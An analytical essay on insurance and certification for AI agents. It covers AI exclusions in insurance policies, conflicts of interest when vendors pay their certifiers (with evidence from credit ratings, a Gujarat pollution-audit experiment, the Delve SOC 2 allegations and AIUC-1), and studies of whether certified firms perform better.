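Until recently, most companies did not need special insurance for AI, because their general policies neither explicitly included nor excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports Trout and colleagues' estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may still be in conventional policies not designed for them.

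Insurers are now trying to remove that exposure, partly because they can't price it. They have little data on how often AI systems fail or what a typical failure costs, and they often don't know which clients use AI or how. Claims are also rising. CSIS cites figures showing that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 137% between 2024 and 2025. The figures come from Testudo, which sells insurance against such lawsuits. Insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause many claims at once.

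American insurers generally file new policy terms with state regulators. In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS. A standard exclusion for generative AI, which any insurer can add to a general liability policy, took effect on 1 January 2026. In July, the publisher of that exclusion confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions for AI agents.

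The 80% is a share of requests, not of policies. An insurer can get an exclusion approved and never use it. American International Group, which filed for one, has said it has no current plans to use it. Many businesses therefore still have silent cover. But an insurer with approval can add the exclusion when a policy renews, so a retailer that checked its cover last year can't assume it still applies.

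Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big I, an American association of insurance agents, quotes an exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity". If a retailer's employee wrongly refused a refund and the shopper's lawyer alleged that an AI made the decision, the insurer might be able to refuse the retailer's claim even if the allegation was false. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, found an exclusion in an actual policy that also removes cover for defence costs, so the retailer would have to pay its own lawyers to prove that no AI was involved. The firm advises that these terms are negotiable.

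Other insurers keep the cover but add a sub-limit, a lower cap for one type of loss. A vendor whose $20 million policy has a $500,000 sub-limit for AI could still show its customers a document with "$20 million" on it. Chubb, which CSIS names among the insurers filing AI exclusions, tells brokers preparing clients for renewal that questions about such gaps are becoming "core renewal conversations" (Chubb, 2026).

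The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, compared 14 types of AI risk with eight common types of business insurance. CSIS reports that coverage was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9, and excluded for 90, or about 80%. That percentage overstates the gap because many of the combinations are odd ones, such as a policy for employment disputes covering patent infringement. A company needs only one of its policies to cover each risk, but for some AI risks none does.

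When every vendor's general policy covered AI without mentioning it, being insured did not set any of them apart. As exclusions spread, "insured" becomes a stronger selling point for a vendor whose policy expressly covers AI, because many competitors lack that cover. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% said they needed cover tailored to AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

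*Covering AI* (Dawson, 2026), an article on Armilla's website, states that large American companies now require AI vendors to carry insurance for AI risks, often with limits above 10 million per claim. Armilla sells this insurance, so it benefits if vendors believe they need it. The requirement could still be useful, because a customer that specifies the risks and the limit learns more than one that asks only whether the vendor is insured. If the 10 million is in dollars, Testudo's highest limit would fall short of such a requirement.

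### Cyber warranties: a market fix or marketing?

Security companies have been making similar promises for longer than AI insurers have. A cyber warranty is a security vendor's promise to pay, or to repair its product, if the product fails. In *Cyber warranties*, Woods and Moore examined what 15 of these warranties covered to find out whether they could be used to tell good products from bad ones in practice. They had the contracts for 12 of them.

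Ten of the 15 covered only defective hardware or software, which the vendor promised to repair or replace. If a faulty firewall let in an attacker who did $3 million of damage, the vendor would repair or replace the firewall but wouldn't pay for the damage. Of the other five, four paid for some of the costs of an attack, such as notifying customers and hiring investigators, and one paid only for ransoms. The maximum payments ranged from $10,000 to $5 million, depending partly on the customer's size. None of the 15 covered regulatory fines or the customer's liability to other people, which are often what a company most wants to insure.

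Conditions narrowed the cover further. Most of the warranties required things like "proper maintenance" without defining them, which leaves room for a dispute after an attack. One vendor made its customer give up the ability to change the product's settings. A backup company excluded breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A company that reviewed source code paid only if the attacker used a publicly known vulnerability, and a monitoring company paid only for attacks by sophisticated, persistent groups. Woods and Moore found the last condition strange, since simpler attacks are presumably easier to detect.

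They concluded that the warranties transferred too little risk to fix the market, but were not pure marketing either. The warranties were most valuable because they stopped vendors from exaggerating. If a vendor advertises protection against all attacks but excludes stolen passwords from its warranty, careful readers can see what the product can't do. AI insurance could have the same benefit, but only if buyers can read the terms. An AI vendor that announces a policy without its exclusions gets the marketing value while leaving buyers unsure what is covered.

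*Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023), a later study by one of the same researchers, was more favourable. It compared buyers' ratings of 31 products that protect laptops and other devices. The five with a warranty averaged 4.81 out of 5 stars, and the rest averaged 4.46. This fits the theory that better vendors offer warranties. But buyers can't easily tell how many attacks a product has stopped, so their ratings may reflect its customer service. And although the study used 13,600 ratings, only five vendors offered warranties, so one or two popular products could account for much of the difference.

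Woods also lists the advertised caps for warranties announced between 2014 and 2023, which ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. Some warranties had conditions that lowered the effective cap. For example, a warranty of "up to $1 million" might pay $1,000 per machine, so a company with 200 machines could claim at most $200,000.

There is much less evidence on what vendors have paid. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reports that the chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike said in 2022 that it had paid no claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. Coalition calls this proof that such warranties are largely marketing, but it sells a competing product, and the absence of paid claims could also mean that CrowdStrike's software worked well. The number of customers who suffered a breach and had a claim refused would help distinguish the two explanations. Buyers of AI insurance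 should ask for the same figure once the policies have existed long enough to produce claims.

### What a small policy can still do

A policy that would cover only a fraction of a disaster can still be worth having, because most failures are smaller. Suppose a retailer's refund agent misreads a promotion and overpays shoppers by $300,000 before anyone notices. If the vendor is liable and has a $5 million policy that clearly covers the mistake, the retailer will probably get most of its money back, even from a start-up with little cash. Very small losses such as Air Canada's would probably fall below the deductible, so the policy wouldn't cover them.

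Narrow, precisely defined cover may be more useful than a broad promise. A retailer that knows its vendor's policy pays only for wrongful refunds, up to $5 million, can insure its other risks separately. If it knows only that the agent is "insured", it can't tell which risks are left. Woods makes a related argument that even a small transfer of liability through a warranty helps buyers find better products.

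An insurer with money at risk also has a reason to examine the agent before selling the policy. If it expects to pay several claims of $300,000 a year, it can save money by making its clients test their refund limits. AIUC's founders make a similar argument about their own company, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, although the carriers appear to bear most of its losses. Armilla says that each of its policies includes an independent certification of the AI system and a risk report, and that it has done more than 500 AI evaluations.

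The insurer's incentive to reduce losses stops at the policy limit. With a $50 million policy, the insurer pays the same amount whether a fault costs customers $50 million or $200 million. It gains from preventing the fault, but not from a safeguard that would only reduce the damage from $200 million to $100 million, such as one that shuts down every affected agent within an hour instead of two. That safeguard would save customers $100 million, so they may have to demand it from the vendor themselves.

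## Do certifiers go easy on the companies that pay them?

An insurer loses money when a product it covers fails and someone makes a claim. A certifier has usually collected its fee by then, and in most schemes the company it examines chose it and paid that fee. This arrangement is usually called issuer-pays, a term from the bond market, where the company that issues a bond pays an agency to rate it.

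It makes sense for vendors to pay for certification. If buyers had to commission the report, each would prefer to wait for someone else to buy it and then borrow a copy. The vendor gains from every sale the report helps to win, so it will cover the whole cost. But a vendor that fails an audit may try a different certifier next year, and other vendors may hear about it. A certifier can keep their business without lying, by accepting weaker evidence, skipping an awkward test or reading a vague requirement generously.

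### Credit ratings before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high grades to many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), securities built from bundles of loans or bonds. Many of those CDOs later defaulted. The issuers paid the agencies, and an issuer that disliked one agency's grade could go to a competitor. These facts alone don't show that the fees inflated the grades, since the agencies could have misjudged the housing market in good faith.

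*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises two studies that offer more direct evidence on the role of money. Griffin and Tang found that, at one credit rating agency, the surveillance team judged collateralised debt obligations more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them. The size of the difference between the teams' judgements predicted which securities the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

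Both results would be expected if fees affected grades. But neither the agencies nor their clients were assigned at random, so other differences between the teams or agencies could explain part of the gap.

Reforms mostly left companies paying their own certifiers. In 2008, New York's attorney general agreed with the rating agencies that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. An agency could then give a low rating and keep its fee, but it could still lose the issuer's next deal. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had earlier supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives, so they tested one with an environmental regulator in India.

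### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chooses and pays an outside firm, which visits three times a year, measures the plant's water and air pollution, and reports the results to the state regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, even though the system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no team could audit more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid about $480 on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the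 measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, and ran through 2009 and 2010. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund, enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.
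- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare what auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution.

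Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. The colleges' repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. A narrow pass probably attracts less attention than a spotless result.

The table covers all the pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the published results on the assumption that auditors never reported a legal reading as illegal.

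| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that were within the legal limit | 56% | 62% |
| Readings that auditors reported as within it | 85% | 67% |
| Illegal readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a reading reported as legal was legal | 66% | 92% |

Buyers of certified AI agents lack the figure in the third row, the share of bad products that pass. In Gujarat, changing how auditors were hired, paid and checked cut that share by more than three-quarters without changing the pollution standard. The exact percentages may not hold for the whole state, because the researchers chose plants for the comparison partly to include auditors who worked under both systems.

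Some of the best evidence in the study comes from the 15 audit firms, out of 34, that worked under both systems at once in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared reports by the same firm, the firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system. The same firms reported differently when their incentives changed, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

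About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mainly because of cleaner water. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, so a good part of the difference came from a few very dirty plants.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many of them were still over the limit afterwards. Those plants were the most likely to be punished after an honest report. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. Similarly, an honest audit of an AI agent will do little to improve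 the agent unless the vendor loses its certificate, its insurance or some customers after a bad result.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once and not at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher pay without doing better work if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeat measurements would do less if plants could still seek out lenient auditors. The reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, by a tentative estimate. It might have worked less well over a longer period if the colleges had begun to collude with the auditors.

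The result may not apply directly to AI. Pollution has a legal limit and is measured with standard instruments, so a second visit can show that the first reading was wrong. The published AIUC-1 requirements set no pass mark for the technical tests. If a second tester found more failures than the first, the certifier could say that the agent had changed or that the tests were different. Leniency would therefore be harder to prove, so AI certifiers could go easy on clients with less risk of being caught than Gujarat's auditors faced.

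### Delve and the near-identical reports

Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and similar audits. It raised $32 million at a valuation of $300 million. On 19 March 2026, an anonymous group of former customers accused it of faking compliance for hundreds of clients (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). The allegations mainly concern SOC 2 reports.

DeepDelver had obtained a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' draft reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, the group alleged that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors had examined anything, and that audit firms then signed them. It says Delve's software supplied ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened. It also says that more than 99%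 of clients over six months went through just two audit firms. One of the two, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

Delve disputes these claims. "We have never signed an audit report," it said in a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors give the final opinions and that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. On 3 April the founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and cherry-picked screenshots, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026).

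SOC 2 reports describe similar controls at similar companies, so templates could explain much of the shared wording. That makes the similarity weaker evidence than it first appears. The case depends more on what the auditors did before they signed, because a template can't explain a reported check if nobody performed it.

Some later developments are less contested. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator, which had backed Delve, cut ties with it. Delve said it would remove substandard audit firms from its network and offer clients free re-audits and penetration tests, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards. Inc. reports that Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms. By April, Delve had in effect conceded that some of its clients' audits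 were not good enough, but its founders still denied that anyone had fabricated evidence.

### Why Delve's customers did not notice

Each client normally saw only its own report, in which a page of standard text would look unremarkable. A reader could notice that the reports matched only by comparing several, which the leak made possible.

But DeepDelver's account suggests that clients noticed many other problems. It says that the software came with almost everything filled in, and that DeepDelver's own company knowingly adopted inaccurate security policies because it lacked the time to rewrite them. When clients asked whether this would pass an audit, Delve told them that it had never failed one. They found this reassuring, although a perfect pass rate should have worried them.

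The price should have worried them too because, as in Gujarat, it was too low to cover the work. Delve first asked the author's company for $15,000 and eventually accepted $6,000 for SOC 2, with an ISO 27001 certification (for information security) and a 200-hour penetration test included. If the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration testers, they would have earned $30 an hour, and nothing would have been left for either audit.

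The clients also had a reason not to look closely at the report, because it helped them sell. DeepDelver says Delve let the author's company publish a web page listing its security measures before the company had done any compliance work, and that the page helped it close deals. Delve's salespeople repeatedly mentioned well-known clients such as Lovable, which led others to assume that someone else had checked. Lovable earned its AIUC-1 certificate four months after the allegations appeared, so a company that was unlucky with one scheme can still take part sincerely in another.

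The clients' own customers had the most to lose and knew the least, because they hadn't seen the pre-filled forms or the price. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how procurement teams demand the report and relax once it arrives. A security measure that is documented but never implemented also causes no visible problems until an attacker exploits the gap, so a buyer could use the product for years without learning that anything was wrong.

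If DeepDelver is right about the two audit firms, Delve's clients were in a worse position than under ordinary issuer-pays. A software company that sends hundreds of clients to one audit firm can take away most of that firm's business, whereas a client that chooses its own auditor can take away only one fee. An auditor that failed one of the software company's clients would therefore risk losing them all.

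In May 2026, the AICPA published guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the guidance to the growing volume of SOC 2 audits. According to the compliance company CertPro, when a firm does many of these audits, reviewers should examine several and look at how the firm uses templates and software platforms. This would probably expose a firm that signed hundreds of copied reports. A more carefully faked report could still pass because, unlike the engineering colleges in Gujarat, the reviewer reads the auditor's files and doesn't go back to the client to repeat the tests.

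### AIUC's four roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, calls this chain of incentives the most consequential question about the scheme and compares it to credit ratings paid for by the issuers being rated. He also cites Zack Korman, who has argued that combining the roles creates a conflict of interest at every step.

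These conflicts could make AIUC lenient, though they don't show that it has been. A company that writes the requirements may avoid any that its best customers would fail. The tester can stop looking once it has found enough faults to seem thorough. The certifier risks losing next year's fee if it refuses a certificate. Every certified vendor is also a likely buyer of insurance.

The money involved is substantial for a start-up. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Kvist agreed that prices broadly run from five figures into six. Vendors pay every year and decide at the end of the year whether to recertify. Kvist added that the companies that want certificates overlap a lot with those that want insurance. AIUC could therefore lose two sources of income by refusing one vendor.

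In the same episode, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani gave an example that supports Schellman's account of AIUC helping vendors prepare. AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they started, and AIUC worked closely with them to put the required safeguards in place and fix the problems the tests found. This was probably good for the product, but AIUC then had to judge work it had helped to do. Under SOC 2, whoever puts the controls in place can't also attest that they work, as DeepDelver points out in its case against Delve.

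Outside auditors reduce some of these conflicts because they assess the vendor's controls, so AIUC no longer judges everything itself. But the vendor chooses which accredited firm to hire, which creates another conflict. Zeltser warns that firms competing for repeat business may examine the evidence less closely, and promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. Only AIUC runs the technical tests for AIUC-1, so a vendor can't switch to a more lenient tester and still get the same certificate, a protection that credit ratings lacked. The vendor can still choose a rival scheme or go without certification.

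### The founders' reply

Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host and an investor in AIUC, asked how the company would avoid what happened to the rating agencies. Kvist replied that an agency such as Moody's had no financial stake in its ratings beyond people's trust, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game".

Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent and that insurers would pay it based on the underwriting result, the profit that remains after claims. If claims were large, AIUC would earn much less or nothing. Kvist added that the insurers would then stop working with AIUC and it would go out of business.

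This is a serious answer, and no rating agency could have given it in 2008. But it applies only to agents that are both certified and insured through AIUC, and a vendor can buy the certificate without the policy. Dattani expects that to happen, and said in the interview that almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing but that some low-risk products may not need insurance. If AIUC passes an uninsured agent too easily, it keeps the fee and pays nothing when the agent fails. The same is true of an insured agent if its policy excludes the kind of failure that occurs.

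Underwriters Laboratories, Kvist's favourite precedent, also differs from AIUC. It grew out of insurers' efforts to reduce their own losses from electrical fires, and the companies that paid for the testing already had capital at risk. AIUC began with the standard and the tests, and brings in other companies' capital to back the policies.

### What would a lenient pass cost?

A certifier's incentive to go easy depends heavily on whose capital is at stake, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a firm like AIUC is unsure about an agent and passes it anyway. The firm earns $40,000 in certification fees and $15,000 in insurance commission, or $55,000 in total. Passing the agent also adds a 20% chance of a $2 million claim. The carrier has promised the firm another $10,000 as a profit commission, which it pays only if the insurance makes money.

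| Who loses what if there is a claim | Amount | Expected loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm loses its profit commission on this policy | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| The firm loses all its commission on this policy | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| The firm loses its profit commission on 100 similar policies | $1 million | $200,000 |
| The carrier pays the claim | $2 million | $400,000 |

In the first row, the firm gains $55,000 and expects to lose $2,000, so its stake in the insurance is far too small to affect the decision. Taking away the ordinary commission as well, which is close to what Dattani described, raises the expected loss to only $5,000. The carrier expects to lose $400,000 from the same decision and would want the firm to refuse.

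The firm would want the same thing only if a claim cost it more than $275,000, because a 20% chance of losing $275,000 cancels out the $55,000 gain. The firm could reach that amount by paying about 14% of each claim itself. That doesn't seem to be the plan, since Dattani said that AIUC prefers to rely on established insurers rather than its own balance sheet.

The third row is more favourable to AIUC. If the carrier calculates the profit commission across all its policies, one $2 million claim could wipe out the bonus on all of them. The firm would then expect to lose $200,000 from a lenient pass, so it should refuse to give one. Dattani's phrase, the profit on "the insurance product", could describe this arrangement.

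Pooling has a weakness, though, because once one large claim has wiped out the year's bonus, the certifier has no bonus left to lose by passing another company leniently, just when its carriers would most want it to be strict. Certifiers also collect their fees right away, while claims may take years, so carriers would need to hold back the bonus until most claims had come in.

AIUC's position could be close to any of the first three rows, because Dattani described the arrangement as something AIUC would set up and gave no percentages. To judge the founders' reply, a buyer would need to know how much of AIUC's commission depends on claims, whether AIUC has to return money already received, and whether the carrier pools results across policies. The buyer should also ask who the carrier is and whether it repeats any of AIUC's tests. AIUC accepted the principle behind these questions when it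 told the Financial Stability Board that an assessor's independence and conflicts of interest should be transparent if a bank relies on outside assurance.

Some critics of having companies pay their own certifiers want the insurer's capital to play a larger role, and LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance for that reason.

### Reputation as a counterweight

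A certifier can also lose future business, which may be worth far more than any commission. Suppose the firm in the example is worth $20 million to its owners, and a claim on a certified agent would make it two percentage points more likely to collapse. A claim would then cost the owners $400,000 on average. With a 20% chance of a claim, the expected loss is $80,000, more than the $55,000 gain. So Kvist's remark that AIUC would go out of business may be a stronger argument than the one about the commission.

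AIUC has particular reason to protect its reputation, because that is most of what it sells. Zeltser writes that new certifications start as assertions and earn credibility through repeated scrutiny. But a start-up also needs early customers, and may care more about signing them this year than about an insurance claim three years away.

The evidence that reputation keeps auditors honest is mixed. In Gujarat's ordinary market, Duflo and colleagues found some sign that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, yet auditors still passed most illegal readings. They expect reputation to matter more where a few large firms dominate, but say recent American history suggests that even there reputation isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Kvist's own example of Moody's supports the same conclusion, since Moody's had its trust at stake.

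AIUC warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a small number of assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If most vendors used AIUC and its tests missed a certain attack, all their agents could be certified despite being vulnerable to it.

Delve's reputation suffered quickly after a leak, and well-known clients and a prominent backer left within weeks. But certifiers lose reputation only for failures that people can see, and nobody sees that a certifier was too lenient until the agent fails. Even then, customers may blame bad luck or the vendor rather than the certifier.

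The carrier has the money and the motive to expose leniency sooner. It could hire a different tester to re-examine certified agents at random, without telling AIUC or the vendor which ones it had picked. If a retest cost $20,000 and reliably prevented the $400,000 expected loss from a lenient pass, retesting would pay for itself as long as more than one in twenty certified agents had passed too easily. If fewer had, the carrier would lose a little money on the retests, but buyers would have better evidence of the certificate's value than any vendor's announcement.

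## Have certified or insured firms proved safer than others?

Researchers have compared certified firms with uncertified ones for several older certification schemes. They could do this because someone other than the certifier had kept records of junk email, toxic emissions, breaches of air-pollution rules or insurance claims.

When certified firms do better than others, the scheme may have changed how they behave, or better firms may have chosen to join. A retailer choosing between two AI agents to handle refunds can mostly ignore this distinction, since it wants the one that fails less often. But a regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether the scheme improves its members, because once every vendor has to join, a certificate no longer distinguishes those that would have been careful anyway.

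### Privacy seals on untrustworthy websites

In the mid-2000s, TRUSTe was the best-known issuer of seals for websites, and Microsoft and eBay both displayed its logo. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites. The data on the sites' behaviour came from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman advised. Its software gave each registration form a separate email address and counted the messages sent to it. It also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware.

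Of the 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of the more than 528,000 sites without it. A visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal. One certified site offered "free" gifts, and the email address that testers gave it received 485 emails a week.

Complex sites have more ways to fail such tests, and their operators might also be keener to get certified, which could alone explain the difference. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison using only sites with downloads or sign-up forms. The gap narrowed but remained statistically significant.

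A bad site could easily get TRUSTe's seal. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and had reportedly revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe's rules also covered less than visitors probably assumed. They concerned privacy, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and keep its seal. Some of the 50 sites may therefore have broken no rule. But the scheme also failed on privacy. In 2004, TRUSTe investigated Gratis Internet and cleared it. Litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users, contrary to its privacy policy.

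The share of untrustworthy sites among the seal's members rose over time. In January 1998, it had 28 members, and none were untrustworthy. By January 2006, it had 1,554, and 3.4% were untrustworthy. This is lower than 5.4% probably because it includes members outside the most popular sites. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so the study judged past members by their current behaviour. The rise therefore reflects which sites joined, not changes in their behaviour after joining. TRUSTe's early members had given the seal a good reputation, which less careful companies could then take advantage of.

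TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion after an early version of his study circulated. It said that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both statements are compatible with Edelman's numbers. If the seal attracted dubious sites and TRUSTe improved each of them a little, certified sites could still have been worse than average. The comparison is good evidence about what visitors could infer from the seal, but it can't show how the same sites would have behaved without certification.

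A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, had a better record. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have handled complaints satisfactorily. Only 3 of its 287 sites, or about 1%, were untrustworthy. If its members had been no better than other sites, about seven would have been untrustworthy, and a result of three or fewer would happen by chance about 7% of the time. The difference is therefore suggestive but not statistically significant. BBBOnLine's checks created a backlog, and it eventually closed the privacy seal to new applicants. Edelman thought it closed the seal because so few sites had joined.

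### Responsible Care and toxic emissions

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's public standing had fallen sharply. Members agreed to more than 100 management practices, none of which set a level of emissions. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association once a year, and no outsider had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

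In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that American factories above a certain size must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from one of its size in the same line of business. Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, exceeded this benchmark more often than non-members did, and they improved more slowly.

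The first finding is weak evidence of adverse selection, in which dirty firms join a programme like Responsible Care to hide their records. Every member of the trade association had to adopt the programme, including companies that had joined the association long before for other reasons. King and Lenox also found little sign that firms joining or leaving after 1990 differed from existing members.

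It is also uncertain whether members improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms that their other measures might have missed, the effect of membership was no longer significant. This test had little data to draw on, because it depends on firms that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. The safest conclusion is that membership did not noticeably speed up improvement.

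Even so, a typical member could truthfully have said that its pollution had fallen substantially since it adopted Responsible Care, because the whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The claim would have been misleading without the figures for non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990 while the members' did not. An AI vendor that reports fewer failures since it was certified needs the same comparison with uncertified vendors, because the underlying models are improving for everyone.

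The industry later replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its response to the research in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) cites a federal report that credits the research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. Publishing an unfavourable comparison may therefore have improved the programme more than its members' annual reports to the association did.

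### Management certificates with better results

The closest precedents for ISO/IEC 42001 are older ISO standards for other kinds of management. ISO 14001, launched in 1996, covers environmental management. A certified plant has to review its environmental practices, assign responsibility for them and have a plan for correcting problems. It doesn't have to show that it pollutes less or breaks fewer rules.

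Potoski and Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* nevertheless found that certified plants complied with the law more often. It studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air-pollution rules, of which 151 held the certificate by December 2001. The average facility was out of compliance for 11.4% of the months in 2000 and 2001, or nearly three months in total. Certification reduced that share by an estimated 7.7 percentage points, or almost two months, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 points.

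The 7.7 points are an estimate of certification's effect, corrected for measured and unmeasured differences between the two groups. To make this correction, Potoski and Prakash first modelled which facilities would join, using their size, emissions, past compliance, inspections and other factors. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to seek the certificate, so it did not simply attract the best ones.

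That correction assumes, among other things, that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing how likely it is to join. Potoski and Prakash defend this by arguing that American air rules mostly prescribe equipment and record-keeping rather than emission quantities, but a dirty plant could also be harder to run within the rules. They report that the result holds without this assumption, although the correction then relies entirely on a statistical assumption about the unmeasured differences.

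The study also treats timing imprecisely, because it counts a plant certified late in 2001 as certified for both years. It is stronger evidence than a simple comparison, but weaker than an experiment such as the one in Gujarat.

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) analysed nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching adopters of ISO 9001, the quality management certificate, with similar non-adopters. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and the survivors' sales, employment and earnings grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

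Matching can make companies similar in what the researchers can measure, but not in what their managers intend. A company that expects to win large customers has more reason to pay for a certificate than one that expects to close next year, so the gains in survival and growth could partly reflect plans made before certification. Injuries, the outcome closest to safety, improved the least. If ISO/IEC 42001 followed the same pattern, certified AI companies would do well commercially while their agents became only slightly safer.

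### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme based on five technical controls against common internet attacks. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

Cyber Essentials has the most impressive figures. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the British government's technology department (DSIT), cites 2022 data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, later put the reduction at 92%, using data from the company that provides the certificate's free insurance. Comparing holders of the same policy is a strength because both groups have the same cover and the same reasons to claim.

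However, neither figure accounts for differences between the organisations that get certified and those that don't. Suppose that 1% of careful organisations and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that certification has no effect on claims. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 20% of uncertified ones are, then 1.9% of the certified group and 8.2% of the uncertified group will claim. The certified group's claim rate would be 77% lower even though certification had prevented no claims.

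Certified organisations seem to be unusual. Just over 31,000 of the more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, according to The Record, a cyber security news site. In DSIT's surveys, organisations that had used the scheme rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that never had. Users also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls without the certificate. If they are right, much of the reduction in claims would have happened anyway.

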